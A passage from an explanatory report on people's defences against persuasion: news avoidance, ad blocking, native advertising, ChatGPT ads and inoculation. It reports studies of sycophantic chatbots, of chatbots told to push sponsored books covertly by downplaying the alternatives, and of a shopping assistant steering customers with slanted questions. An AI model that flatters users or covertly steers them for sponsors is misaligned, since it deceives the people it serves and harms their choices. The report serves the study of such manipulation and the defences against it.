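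Two months after the experiment ended, most participants had also returned on their own to their old viewing habits and opinions. PolitiFact quotes Broockman's explanation that partisan media have power partly because their "consumers don't want to watch alternatives". Getting past the filter once therefore had little lasting effect, good or bad. The influence of an AI system that people consult every day would not fade in this way, because its users keep coming back.

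### Avoiding the news and meeting it anyway

In a survey of 48 countries and territories by the Reuters Institute (2026), 42% of respondents said they sometimes or often avoid the news, the same as the previous year but up from 29% in 2017. The share was at least 60% in each of Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey. Across the 46 markets with comparable data, the proportion of people who are very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46%.

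People seem to avoid news mainly to feel better. *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide* (Singh, 2026) lists reasons from the Institute's 2025 report. Of the reasons it lists, the most common was the effect of news on people's mood (39%), followed by exhaustion at the amount of it (31%). Avoiding news reduces exposure to all political persuasion, including honest persuasion. It also leaves people with less knowledge to draw on when a political argument does reach them, and Zaller's model implies that such people are the easiest to persuade.

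Political arguments still reach them, because avoiding a news programme is easier than avoiding news in a feed. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news in the Reuters Institute's survey. Yet most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news there only when they are using the app for other reasons. X and YouTube are the only networks that more than half of users consider a useful way to get news. When someone opens Instagram to see friends' photographs, the company's ranking software selects any news that appears. The person can still scroll past a news item, but their choice of source has not kept it off the screen.

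People also use sources they do not trust. In the same survey, 37% trusted most news, 22% trusted news on social media, and 20% trusted answers from AI chatbots, but weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The Reuters Institute attributes the reliance on social platforms to convenience, which fits the view that people choose what is useful. People who distrust these sources still see their messages, though they may be more sceptical of them.

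All these figures are self-reported. A 28-year-old British woman told the Institute's researchers that she knew she got some news from Instagram but had not realised how much. People who say they avoid the news may also see more of it than they think.

### Filtering by agreement

Agreeing with a message or finding it interesting doesn't show that it is accurate. Suppose a reader has an opinion on 100 factual questions and is right about 80 of them. On each question they come across one true message and one false one, and they read only the one that agrees with them. They will read 80 true messages and 20 false ones, so their filter is exactly as accurate as they already were. The 20 false messages all concern questions they had wrong, and on each of those questions they skipped the message that would have corrected them.

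It therefore protects people well from false messages that contradict what they correctly believe, but not from a persuader who pushes them further in a direction they already lean, or who agrees with them long enough to get them to listen.

Chatbots are well suited to this because many are already sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice,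 and those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users also trusted sycophantic models more. This held across personalities and the situations people discussed, so the effect isn't limited to especially vain or gullible people. A persuader who flatters can therefore gain trust as well as attention.

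Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them, and object. Participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people use or avoid chatbots for personal advice, complained of "pandering" and of a chatbot that was "too pro-me". Others valued the same behaviour, often because they had few people to confide in. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar division among ChatGPT users. Some no longer knew which of its answers to believe, while others, particularly people with low self-esteem or few friends, saw its agreement as friendliness or emotional support. Noticing flattery can therefore help some people filter what a chatbot tells them, but people who especially want its company have less reason to use that filter.

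Chatbots do not seem to be growing steadily more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate chatbots' replies for flattery and for agreement with the user, and found no substantial trend over time. But when the researchers instructed chatbots to be more sycophantic, both ratings rose in every task, and these chatbots scored higher than any of the ordinary models in the comparison. Anyone who can write a chatbot's instructions can probably make it more agreeable than the version its developer released.

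None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot that begins by agreeing is better at changing minds afterwards. Hart and colleagues' data suggest that it might be. The preference for agreeing information was weaker among people who had just received support for their view (d = 0.16) than among those who had received neither support nor a challenge (d = 0.38). Reassured people may feel less need to defend themselves. But this is weak evidence, because the difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies that had deliberately varied the support. To change someone's mind, a persuader must also eventually say something the listener does not already believe. Its task is easier if the aim is only to make someone more certain of a view they already hold, or to get them to act on it.

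### Choosing sources by their record

A preference for familiar sources can also be reasonable. Nobody has time to check everything, and a newspaper that has usually been right deserves more attention than one that has usually been wrong. Suppose one source is right nine times in ten and another six times in ten, and their errors are independent. If they contradict each other on a yes-or-no question and there is no other evidence, the odds are six to one that the better source is right. A reader with time for only one of them should read that one, even if it shares their politics. An observer may not be able to tell this reader from one who is avoiding dissonance.

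The defence works only if people judge a source's record accurately, and they often have little evidence to judge it by. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, linked Americans' survey answers to their web browsing and found that they rarely visited the other party's news outlets but held hostile views of them. Peterson and Kagalwala argue that these views rest on inaccurate stereotypes and that reading the outlets can improve them. The Fox viewers are a partial counterexample. After a month of watching CNN, they thought no better of it, but they thought less of Fox and were more likely to say that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump. They had still learned something about Fox's record that they could not have learned from Fox itself.

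A reader can test a source's record by looking at cases where the truth later became clear, such as election forecasts or company results, including cases where the source contradicted the reader's own view. This is harder with an AI persuader. A new account or website has no record, and a chatbot's good record may come from a different kind of task. Someone who has seen a chatbot fix a hundred spreadsheets still has very little evidence about what it will say on immigration, especially if somebody else has since rewritten its instructions.

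## Avoiding and blocking advertising

Most newspapers, channels and apps carry advertising, so people who choose a source also get messages from whoever has paid to appear in it. Readers and users defend themselves in three ways. They learn not to look at advertisements, which lowers attention. They recognise a sales attempt and discount it, which lowers acceptance. They also install software that removes advertisements before they reach the screen, which lowers exposure. All three depend on telling an advertisement from the content around it, and advertisers have spent decades making that harder.

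### Not looking

Jan Panero Benway and David Lane named the first defence in *Banner Blindness* (1998). They asked people to find particular information on a website and put some of the necessary links in a large, colourful banner at the top of the page, away from the other links. Participants often missed these links, although they were the most conspicuous thing on the page. People had learned what advertisements look like and skipped useful links that only looked like advertisements, which makes this a false alarm.

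Later researchers tracked people's eye movements. In *Internet Advertising: Is Anybody Watching?* (2003), Xavier Drèze and François-Xavier Hussherr found that web users avoided looking at about half of the banners. In *High-Cost Banner Blindness* (2005), Burke, Hornof and colleagues had people search for headlines on pages with banners. The participants rarely looked straight at the banners and remembered very little about them, but the banners still slowed their search, so ignoring an advertisement takes some effort even when it works.

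The habit of ignoring advertisements depends heavily on their position. In *Text Advertising Blindness* (2011), Owens, Chaparro and Palmer put the information people needed into plain text advertisements. People missed it more often on the right of the page, where they expected advertising, than at the top. But people don't ignore advertisements completely. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Is Banner Blindness Genuine?* (2011), Hervet and colleagues found that most participants looked at a text advertisement at least once during a visit.

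Even a glance at an advertisement can have some effect. Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007) showed people banners while they read an article. The more often a banner had appeared, the more people liked it, even though they were poor at recognising it. A glance may therefore help sell a brand of toothpaste, but it is much less likely to persuade someone of a political argument.

### Recognising a sales attempt

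Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described the second defence in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). In their account, people draw on what they know about the subject, about the person trying to persuade them, and about persuasion itself, including what tactics sellers use and why. They build up their knowledge of persuasion over a lifetime, from their own experience and from what others tell them.

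People interpret an action differently once they realise it is a tactic. A shop assistant might tell a customer that a coat suits her. She has a reason to buy it if she takes this as an honest opinion, but if she remembers that the assistant earns a commission, she learns more about the assistant than about the coat. The coat may still suit her, so if she discounts everything shop assistants say, she will sometimes reject good advice. But she can discount it without knowing anything about coats, which makes this defence useful against a persuader who knows far more than she does.

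Suspecting a persuader's motives takes some spare mental capacity. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani compared people who imagined themselves as the customer with people who watched the sale. The customers, who had to keep up with the conversation, were less likely to suspect a flattering salesperson's motives, unless the motive was obvious. An AI that makes claims as fast as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with human experts keeps its listener very busy. Listeners can be suspicious more easily when they know from the start that someone is selling.

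### Blocking by software

An ad blocker makes the decision without needing anyone's attention. When a browser opens a page, it requests dozens of separate files, often from many different companies' servers. The blocker compares each request with a filter list, a text file containing tens of thousands of rules. Volunteers maintain the best-known list, EasyList. Its rules do three main jobs:

- A network rule matches the address of a request, such as any file from a known advertising server, and the blocker cancels the request.
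- A cosmetic rule matches part of the page itself, such as a box that the site's own code calls "sponsored", and the blocker hides it.
- An exception rule lets something through, usually because blocking it would break a website.

None of these rules depends on the advertisement's message, so making it more persuasive doesn't help it get past them. But advertisers can move to a new address, and volunteers must then write a new rule. In *Who Filters the Filters*, Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2020) applied EasyList to 10,000 websites over about two months and found that about 90% of its network rules gave users no benefit in ordinary browsing. Volunteers had kept adding rules without removing old ones.

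In 2023 eyeo, which owns Adblock Plus and earns money by letting some advertisements through, estimated that about 900 million devices were blocking ads. In surveys, about three in ten internet users typically say they use a blocker at least sometimes. Blockers work best in a web browser. They have much less control inside a phone app, where the app's owner can deliver posts and advertisements from the same servers.

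Publishers have tried to counter ad blocking because it costs them money. Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan (2018), in *The Effect of Ad Blocking on Website Traffic and Quality*, found that each additional percentage point of a site's visitors who blocked ads reduced its traffic by about 0.67% over 35 months, apparently because sites with less revenue got worse. Many sites now run scripts that detect a blocker and ask the visitor to turn it off or pay. Zhu and colleagues found such scripts on about 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites in 2018. From 2016, Facebook made advertisements harder for software to distinguish from posts, and it later broke up the word "Sponsored" in the page's code so that people could read it but simple filtering rules could not detect it.

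Browser makers also decide what blockers can do. Google's Chrome used to let an extension inspect each request and decide whether to cancel it. Under a newer system called Manifest V3, the extension must give Chrome most of its blocking rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google finished removing the older extensions in 2025, including the full version of the popular blocker uBlock Origin, which Firefox continued to support. Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos compared old and new versions of several blockers in *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) and found no significant loss of effectiveness. But Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, now sets limits on the most common kind of ad blocker.

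YouTube, which Google also owns, began refusing to play videos for many people with ad blockers in 2023. It later tested inserting advertisements into the video stream instead of sending them as separate files. SponsorBlock filters advertisements that video makers read aloud. Its users mark where a sponsor's message starts and ends, and the software skips that part for other users. Because every viewer gets the same video, one person's marks can work for thousands of others.

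### What happens when people see fewer ads

Since 2013, Meta has kept advertisements out of the Facebook newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to measure how much advertising bothers people. In 2022 they offered 53,083 users in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month, with a chance that the offer would be paid. If advertisements are a serious nuisance, people who don't see them should value Facebook more and want more money to give it up.

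The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook, and the median user with them wanted $31.04. The difference could easily be chance, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more. Advertisements may bother people very little, discovering products may make up for the annoyance, or people may have become so good at scrolling past advertisements that removing them changes little. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it measures how people value Facebook, not whether the advertisements persuaded them. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta at the time.

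Allcott and colleagues studied persuasion more directly in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025). For six weeks before the election, they removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in their experiment. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to people who already supported the candidate, and many asked for money, so they had little opportunity to change opinions.

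Commercial advertising usually has a small effect on behaviour. In *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Online Consumer Behavior* (2022), Vilma Todri estimated that people who adopt a blocker spend about 1.45% less online, and that the brands losing sales are ones they had not bought before. Blocking therefore protects established brands as well as shoppers. Small effects are hard to rule out, and an advertisement can be profitable even if its effect is too small for most experiments to detect. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 large advertising experiments in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015) and found that the confidence interval for the return on advertising spending was typically more than 100 percentage points wide.

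### Advertisements that look like articles

Native advertising is paid material that looks like the editorial content around it, such as a sponsored article on a newspaper's website. It appears where readers are already looking, so they can no longer identify it by its position. Readers who do not recognise it as an advertisement have no reason to apply what they know about sales tactics.

Few readers recognise sponsored articles as advertising. For *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a news page containing a sponsored article, and only 17 (7%) identified it as advertising. The labels varied in wording and position, and plain words such as "advertising" worked better than phrases such as "brand voice". In a second experiment, which used eye-tracking, about 90% of readers noticed a label in the middle of the article, compared with 40% for one at the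 top, where publishers often put them. Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski tested 738 American adults in *Reducing Native Advertising Deception* (2019), and fewer than one in ten recognised the sponsored article.

In *Blurred Lines* (2017), staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, redesigned the labels on real search and native advertisements and tested them on 48 people. More people recognised the advertisements with the new labels, but many still did not.

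### Advertising in AI assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to PPC Land, it first charged $60 per thousand views and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000. By 31 August, advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, as OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that the ads covered 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. That was up from 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

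OpenAI's main ad format is a card below the chatbot's reply. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, the card contains the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. Advertisers bid for views or clicks in an auction that also takes account of relevance, and OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. The software chooses a card to suit the current conversation and, if the user allows it, their earlier chats.

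In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that they are labeled and kept separate from answers, and that advertisers never see users' chats. OpenAI shows no ads to people on the Plus, Pro and business plans or to users it believes are under 18. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. At launch, OpenAI also kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, which prevents political campaigns from advertising in those conversations for as long as the rule lasts.

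OpenAI also separates advertising from answers in ChatGPT's software. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that searches for suitable advertisements, with a language model reading the conversation to nominate candidates. The conversation therefore affects which advertisements are chosen, but by design the advertisements do not affect the reply. Users have to trust OpenAI on this because they cannot tell from a single answer whether a sponsor influenced it.

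This arrangement leaves the old defences mostly intact, because people can easily learn to ignore a labelled card in a fixed place. In March OpenAI reported that users rarely dismissed the advertisements and that its measures of trust had not fallen. Users may leave the cards open because they like them, or because they have stopped noticing them.

Newer formats are harder to ignore. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes labelled picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image and are separate from that image. Someone waiting for a picture has little else to look at, unlike the people who developed banner blindness while looking for something else.

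In September OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Clicking on one of these advertisements opens a conversation with a chatbot working for the advertiser. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026) relays an early description from someone who had seen the set-up screens. OpenAI's software first builds a profile of the business from its website. The advertiser then writes instructions for the agent and can connect it to a product list and a form for collecting customers' details. If clicks on these advertisements cost the usual $3 to $5, a business will pay about as much to start a conversation as the $3.63 that Chen and colleagues paid to recruit people through Meta. The customer at least knows that the agent works for a seller, but the agent, unlike a banner, can reply to what the customer says.

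### Sponsored recommendations inside the answer

A chatbot could also promote a product within the answer itself. OpenAI's rival Anthropic mocked the idea in a series of commercials, one of which showed an assistant drifting from fitness advice to selling insoles. BestMediaInfo reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commercials dishonest and said that OpenAI would never run such advertisements because its users would reject them. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% called advertisements in chatbot responses unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable, but users can't reject advertisements they don't notice.

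In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues tested a chatbot that worked products into its replies. The study had 179 participants, who each used a chatbot for about half an hour. Some saw a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the replies, some saw no disclosure, and some used a version without advertisements. About half of those shown the link did not notice it. With GPT-4o and no disclosure, participants rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements, partly because they mistook the links to sponsors for references. Once they learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative. One participant found that the chatbot had promoted the design software Canva in a cover letter, where an employer would have read it as the applicant's own opinion.

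The strongest evidence on what people actually choose comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Software secretly designated a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models.

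| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

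Chance would give about 20%. Telling the model to persuade was enough to sell books, but the conversational format was not, since putting a book first did little either on a search page or in a chat. The results did not differ clearly among the five models.

The chatbot promoted sponsored books largely by making the alternatives less appealing. It added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly, and these two patterns predicted a sponsored choice better than any of its praise for the sponsored books. Outright fabrication was rare, so a reader who checked the claims about a sponsored book would have missed much of the persuasion, which came from what the chatbot left out about the others.

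The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Labels may also help more than this result suggests, because the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points and the labelled version ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Even a 12-point reduction would remove less than a third of the chatbot's effect. The detection figures for this group are hard to interpret because someone who saw the labels but did not think the chatbot was biased counted as having detected nothing.

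People who had been steered did not value their books less. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 instead of the book, about the same share in every group kept the book. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of each persuasion group switched from the book to the money. Either the chatbot had made people want the books, or most of the books were good enough that the choice hardly mattered. All of them cost $10 or less and came from lists of readers' favourites. Participants had also agreed not to look elsewhere. Someone choosing a loan or a medical treatment has more reason to do so, because they have more to lose from a bad recommendation.

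### The cues that each defence needs

These experiments tested a kind of advertising that OpenAI has ruled out. ChatGPT's cards are closer to the first two rows of the table above. The cards differ from a promoted answer in the cues each provides for the three defences.

| Defence | Cue it needs | Card below an answer | Promotion inside an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | A usual position | Available | Gone, because the user came to read the answer |
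| Recognising a sales attempt | A familiar format or a known seller | Available | Gone, unless a label restores it |
| Blocking by software | A separate address or part of the page | Available in a browser | Gone, because the promotion is part of the text |

Knowing the source can mislead people. A customer discounts what a shop assistant says because she knows who pays the assistant. A chatbot's user also knows who is speaking, but may not know that a sponsor has paid for a particular sentence. The user then trusts the sponsor's message because the chatbot has answered other questions well.

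Shared blocklists do not carry over easily to chatbots. Volunteers can mark an advertising server or a sponsor's message in a video because everyone receives the same thing, but a chatbot writes each reply afresh, so no one can list it in advance. Software could instead check each reply for slanted comparisons, but unlike an ordinary ad blocker, it would have to judge the content.

One remaining defence is to ask the model for a table of options, which people can do every time without waiting for a cue. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models instructed to favour a sponsored product. A user request of about 30 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten openly available models and to zero in two from OpenAI. A table gives each option the same space, which makes it harder to praise one and neglect the rest. But the request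 works only if the model follows the user over the company that runs it, and a company could write firmer instructions.

A model can also steer people through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping assistant asked simulated customers a question about what they wanted and then chose a product for them. The sponsored product was the best one in 16 of 40 cases. The assistant chose it 16 times after neutral questions and 28 times after questions picked to favour the sponsor, and all 12 extra choices left the customer worse off. Human shoppers might volunteer what the assistant failed to ask. If they do not, even a fair comparison table will compare the products on the wrong features.

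## Inoculation, warnings and labels

Choosing sources and blocking advertisements keep messages away from people. Once someone is reading a message or talking to a chatbot, their only remaining filter is their own resistance to the argument. Psychologists have tried to build up that resistance in advance, mostly through McGuire's method of inoculation. Warning people that someone is about to try to persuade them takes less effort, and labeling the speaker as an AI takes the least.

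### How inoculation works

*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes two main ingredients of inoculation, a warning of an attack and a refutation given before the attack arrives. The full procedure has four steps. Suppose a teacher wants pupils to keep believing that they should brush their teeth after every meal.

1. The teacher warns them that someone may soon attack this belief. Until then they may never have thought that it needed defending.
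2. The teacher presents a weak version of the attack, such as one sentence claiming that brushing wears away the enamel.
3. The teacher refutes it, perhaps by explaining that a soft brush removes too little enamel to matter.
4. The pupils practise counterarguing, which means producing objections of their own, on paper or in their heads.

The warning motivates people to prepare a defense, and they can use the refutation to build it. The weak argument has to be strong enough to worry them but not to persuade them.

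William McGuire first tested inoculation with Demetrios Papageorgis, in an experiment published in 1961. They chose truisms, beliefs that almost everyone accepted and hardly anyone had heard disputed, including one about toothbrushing, and measured students' agreement on a 15-point scale. Students who met no attack averaged about 12.6, while unprepared students who read an essay attacking the belief averaged 6.6. Students who had read arguments in favour of the belief two days before the attack averaged only 7.4. Those who had worked through weak attacks and their refutations averaged 10.3, so the refutations prevented about 60% of the drop in agreement.

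In a companion experiment, refutation protected students almost as well against arguments it had not covered. This matters for defending against an AI persuader, because nobody can list its arguments beforehand.

Inoculation works whether or not the belief is true. Another of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, advice that health authorities later dropped. A student inoculated to defend that belief would presumably have been slower to accept the change.

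In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the research that followed. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than unprepared people by 0.43 standard deviations, which puts the average inoculated person ahead of about two-thirds of the unprepared. The advantage over people who had only read supporting arguments was half as large, at 0.22. Banas and Rains also confirmed that protection extends to arguments the inoculation had not refuted. Contrary to the theory, inoculations that made people feel more threatened did not produce more resistance.

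According to 1619 Education, McGuire thought inoculation worked only for beliefs that nobody had challenged before, which would have ruled out most political subjects. The psychologist Sander van der Linden doubted this and tested more than 2,000 people on climate change. Participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Telling them the figure was 97% raised their estimates by about 20 points, but the gain disappeared when they then saw a misleading petition signed by supposed dissenting scientists. A short warning about such tactics preserved about 6 points of the gain, and a detailed refutation of the petition preserved about 13.

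### From claims to techniques

Van der Linden's team knew which petition people would see. Defenders seldom know that much, and nobody could refute in advance the dozens of claims an AI persuader can make in a single conversation. Van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and others at Cambridge therefore began to inoculate people against manipulation techniques, because there are far fewer techniques than claims.

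The best-known inoculation tool is a free online game called *Bad News*. It covers six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling (Tech4Humanity Lab, 2025). *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes how players run a fake news operation and choose which stories to publish, trying to gain followers without letting a credibility meter fall to zero. A game takes about 15 minutes. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute version about COVID-19, covers three techniques. To test the games, researchers usually ask people to rate the reliability of true and fake posts before and after playing.

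Short videos can reach more people. In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues ran 90-second videos as YouTube advertisements, each explaining a manipulation technique such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, reports that the videos reached about 5.4 million users at a cost of about five cents a view. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers and a comparison group to name the technique used in a headline. About 22,600 people answered, and those who had seen a video were about 5 percentage points more likely to be right.

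At that price, each additional person who could name the technique cost about a dollar, far less than Chen and colleagues estimate a chatbot campaign would spend per persuaded voter. But answering a quiz question correctly is a much smaller change than switching a vote. The videos also had to get past people's ordinary defences against advertising, and more than four in five users shown one watched less than 30 seconds of it. The headlines in the quiz were all manipulative, so it could not test whether viewers had also become suspicious of honest ones.

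### Better judgment or more suspicion

A person can catch more manipulative messages by getting better at telling them from honest ones, or simply by distrusting everything a little more. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two. Let H be the share of manipulative items that a person flags as manipulative, and F the share of honest items that they flag by mistake. Then:

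d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52. The score d′ measures discernment, and it is zero for someone who is guessing. The score c measures whether the person generally leans toward flagging things or not flagging them. It is negative if they are quick to flag and zero if they lean neither way.

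Suppose that before a training course people flag 70% of manipulative items and 30% of honest ones. Their d′ is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05, and c is 0. After the course they flag 80% and 42%, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.20, or 1.04, and c is −0.32. They have become more suspicious but no better at telling manipulative items from honest ones, yet a researcher who looked only at H would report a success. In an inbox with 10 manipulative messages and 90 honest ones, the course would lead them to catch one more manipulative message and reject about 11 more honest ones.

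Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suspected that something like this had happened with the games. They reanalysed five published studies for which they could get ratings of both true and fake items. Participants had used seven-point scales, so the researchers measured discernment as the chance that a person rates a random true item as more reliable than a random fake one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their index of suspicion runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the person called more items false.

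| Game and study | People | Discernment, before and after | Suspicion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, voluntary online survey (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, experiment (2020) | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, one set of test items (2020) | 480 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, another set of items (2020) | 480 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.14, 0.17 |
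| *Bad News*, experiment (2021) | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, experiment (2021) | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |

Suspicion rose clearly in every row except the fourth. Discernment rose clearly only in the top and bottom rows, and there are reasons to discount both results. In the online survey, the researchers wrote the three fake items but took the two true ones from real news events, so players may have learned to spot differences that had little to do with truth. In the *Go Viral!* experiment, a control group that did not play the game also improved, from 0.84 to 0.86.

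Four teams later repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with a larger number of true tweets. In all four replications, the game reduced people's belief in false tweets, and it reduced their belief in true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount.

The inventors of the games have since replied with far more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), including van der Linden, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, similarly found that inoculated people judged misinformation less credible (d = −0.36) and real information more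 credible (d = 0.20), though they were not detectably less willing to share misinformation.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford writes that the reply moved him towards thinking that inoculation works. But all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, and he worries that they may share a flaw, such as using unrealistically obvious fakes. If so, they deserve much less weight than 33 independent experiments would. Stafford also cites Hoes and colleagues (2024) as independent evidence that people become more sceptical of everything. Those experiments concerned fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, so they bear on inoculation only indirectly, and the four replications are stronger evidence against it.

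Both sides agree that inoculated people flag more fake items. They disagree about whether these people also flag more honest items, and the result depends heavily on which honest items the researcher picks. If these are plain reports of well-known events, hardly anyone will flag them. *Bad News* players also spend the whole game producing fake news, so they get no practice at recognising real news. Adding such practice seems to help. In a series of experiments, players who also did an exercise with feedback became more discerning than those who only played, mainly because they got better at recognising real news.

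Even the favourable effects can be narrow. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an inoculation that stressed accuracy. People became slightly better at judging false statements that favoured delaying climate action, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but no better at judging true statements or false ones that supported climate action.

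### Decay and boosters

Banas and Rains found that protection weakened after about two weeks. Later work suggests that people mostly forget what they learned. In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported that *Bad News* still had an effect after three months if participants took regular tests in the meantime, which apparently served as practice. Without those tests, most of the effect disappeared within two months.

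*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Inoculation through texts and videos could protect people for about a month, while the effect of an inoculation game wore off sooner. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the protection last longer.

A school trial had less encouraging results under ordinary conditions. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) had classes at a Swedish school play *Bad News* for about half an hour and then discuss it with their teacher. A single lesson like this is about as much as most schools would manage. About three months later, the players were no better than other students at judging true and false news. The trial could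 easily have missed a small benefit, because it ended with 459 students and the researchers had calculated that even 1,000 would reveal only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

The fading of inoculation's effect matters more when the persuader is always available. An election campaign ends on a known date, so a public body could schedule a booster lesson for the week before. But someone who uses a chatbot every day may encounter a persuasive argument at any time, including months after their last lesson.

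### Inoculation against AI persuaders

The techniques in *Bad News* are those used by trolls and conspiracy websites, but the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive relied on large numbers of factual claims. Someone who has learned to watch for outrage and fake accounts will find little of either in a calm list of statistics, even if some of the statistics are false.

A more suitable inoculation would cover the techniques AI persuaders use. People could see a one-sided list of true facts and then the facts it left out, or learn that twenty arguments are not better than three if nobody has checked them. Komissarov proposes something close to this for AI in general. Students would start out enthusiastic, then be fooled by an AI in a setting where mistakes do little harm, and then learn to judge when to accept an answer, check it or take it to a human expert. Komissarov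 has taught a course along these lines and saw students progress in roughly that order, but calls the use of inoculation against AI untested.

No published trial has yet tested the whole procedure, in which people see and refute a weakened AI argument and then face a real AI persuader. Designers have begun to work on software that exposes manipulative tactics, as in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). Researchers have tested only the warning part of inoculation directly against AI.

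### Warning people beforehand

Warnings can work without including a refutation. In experiments from 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that students who knew a few minutes ahead what a speaker would argue used the time to think of objections, and the speech then persuaded them less.

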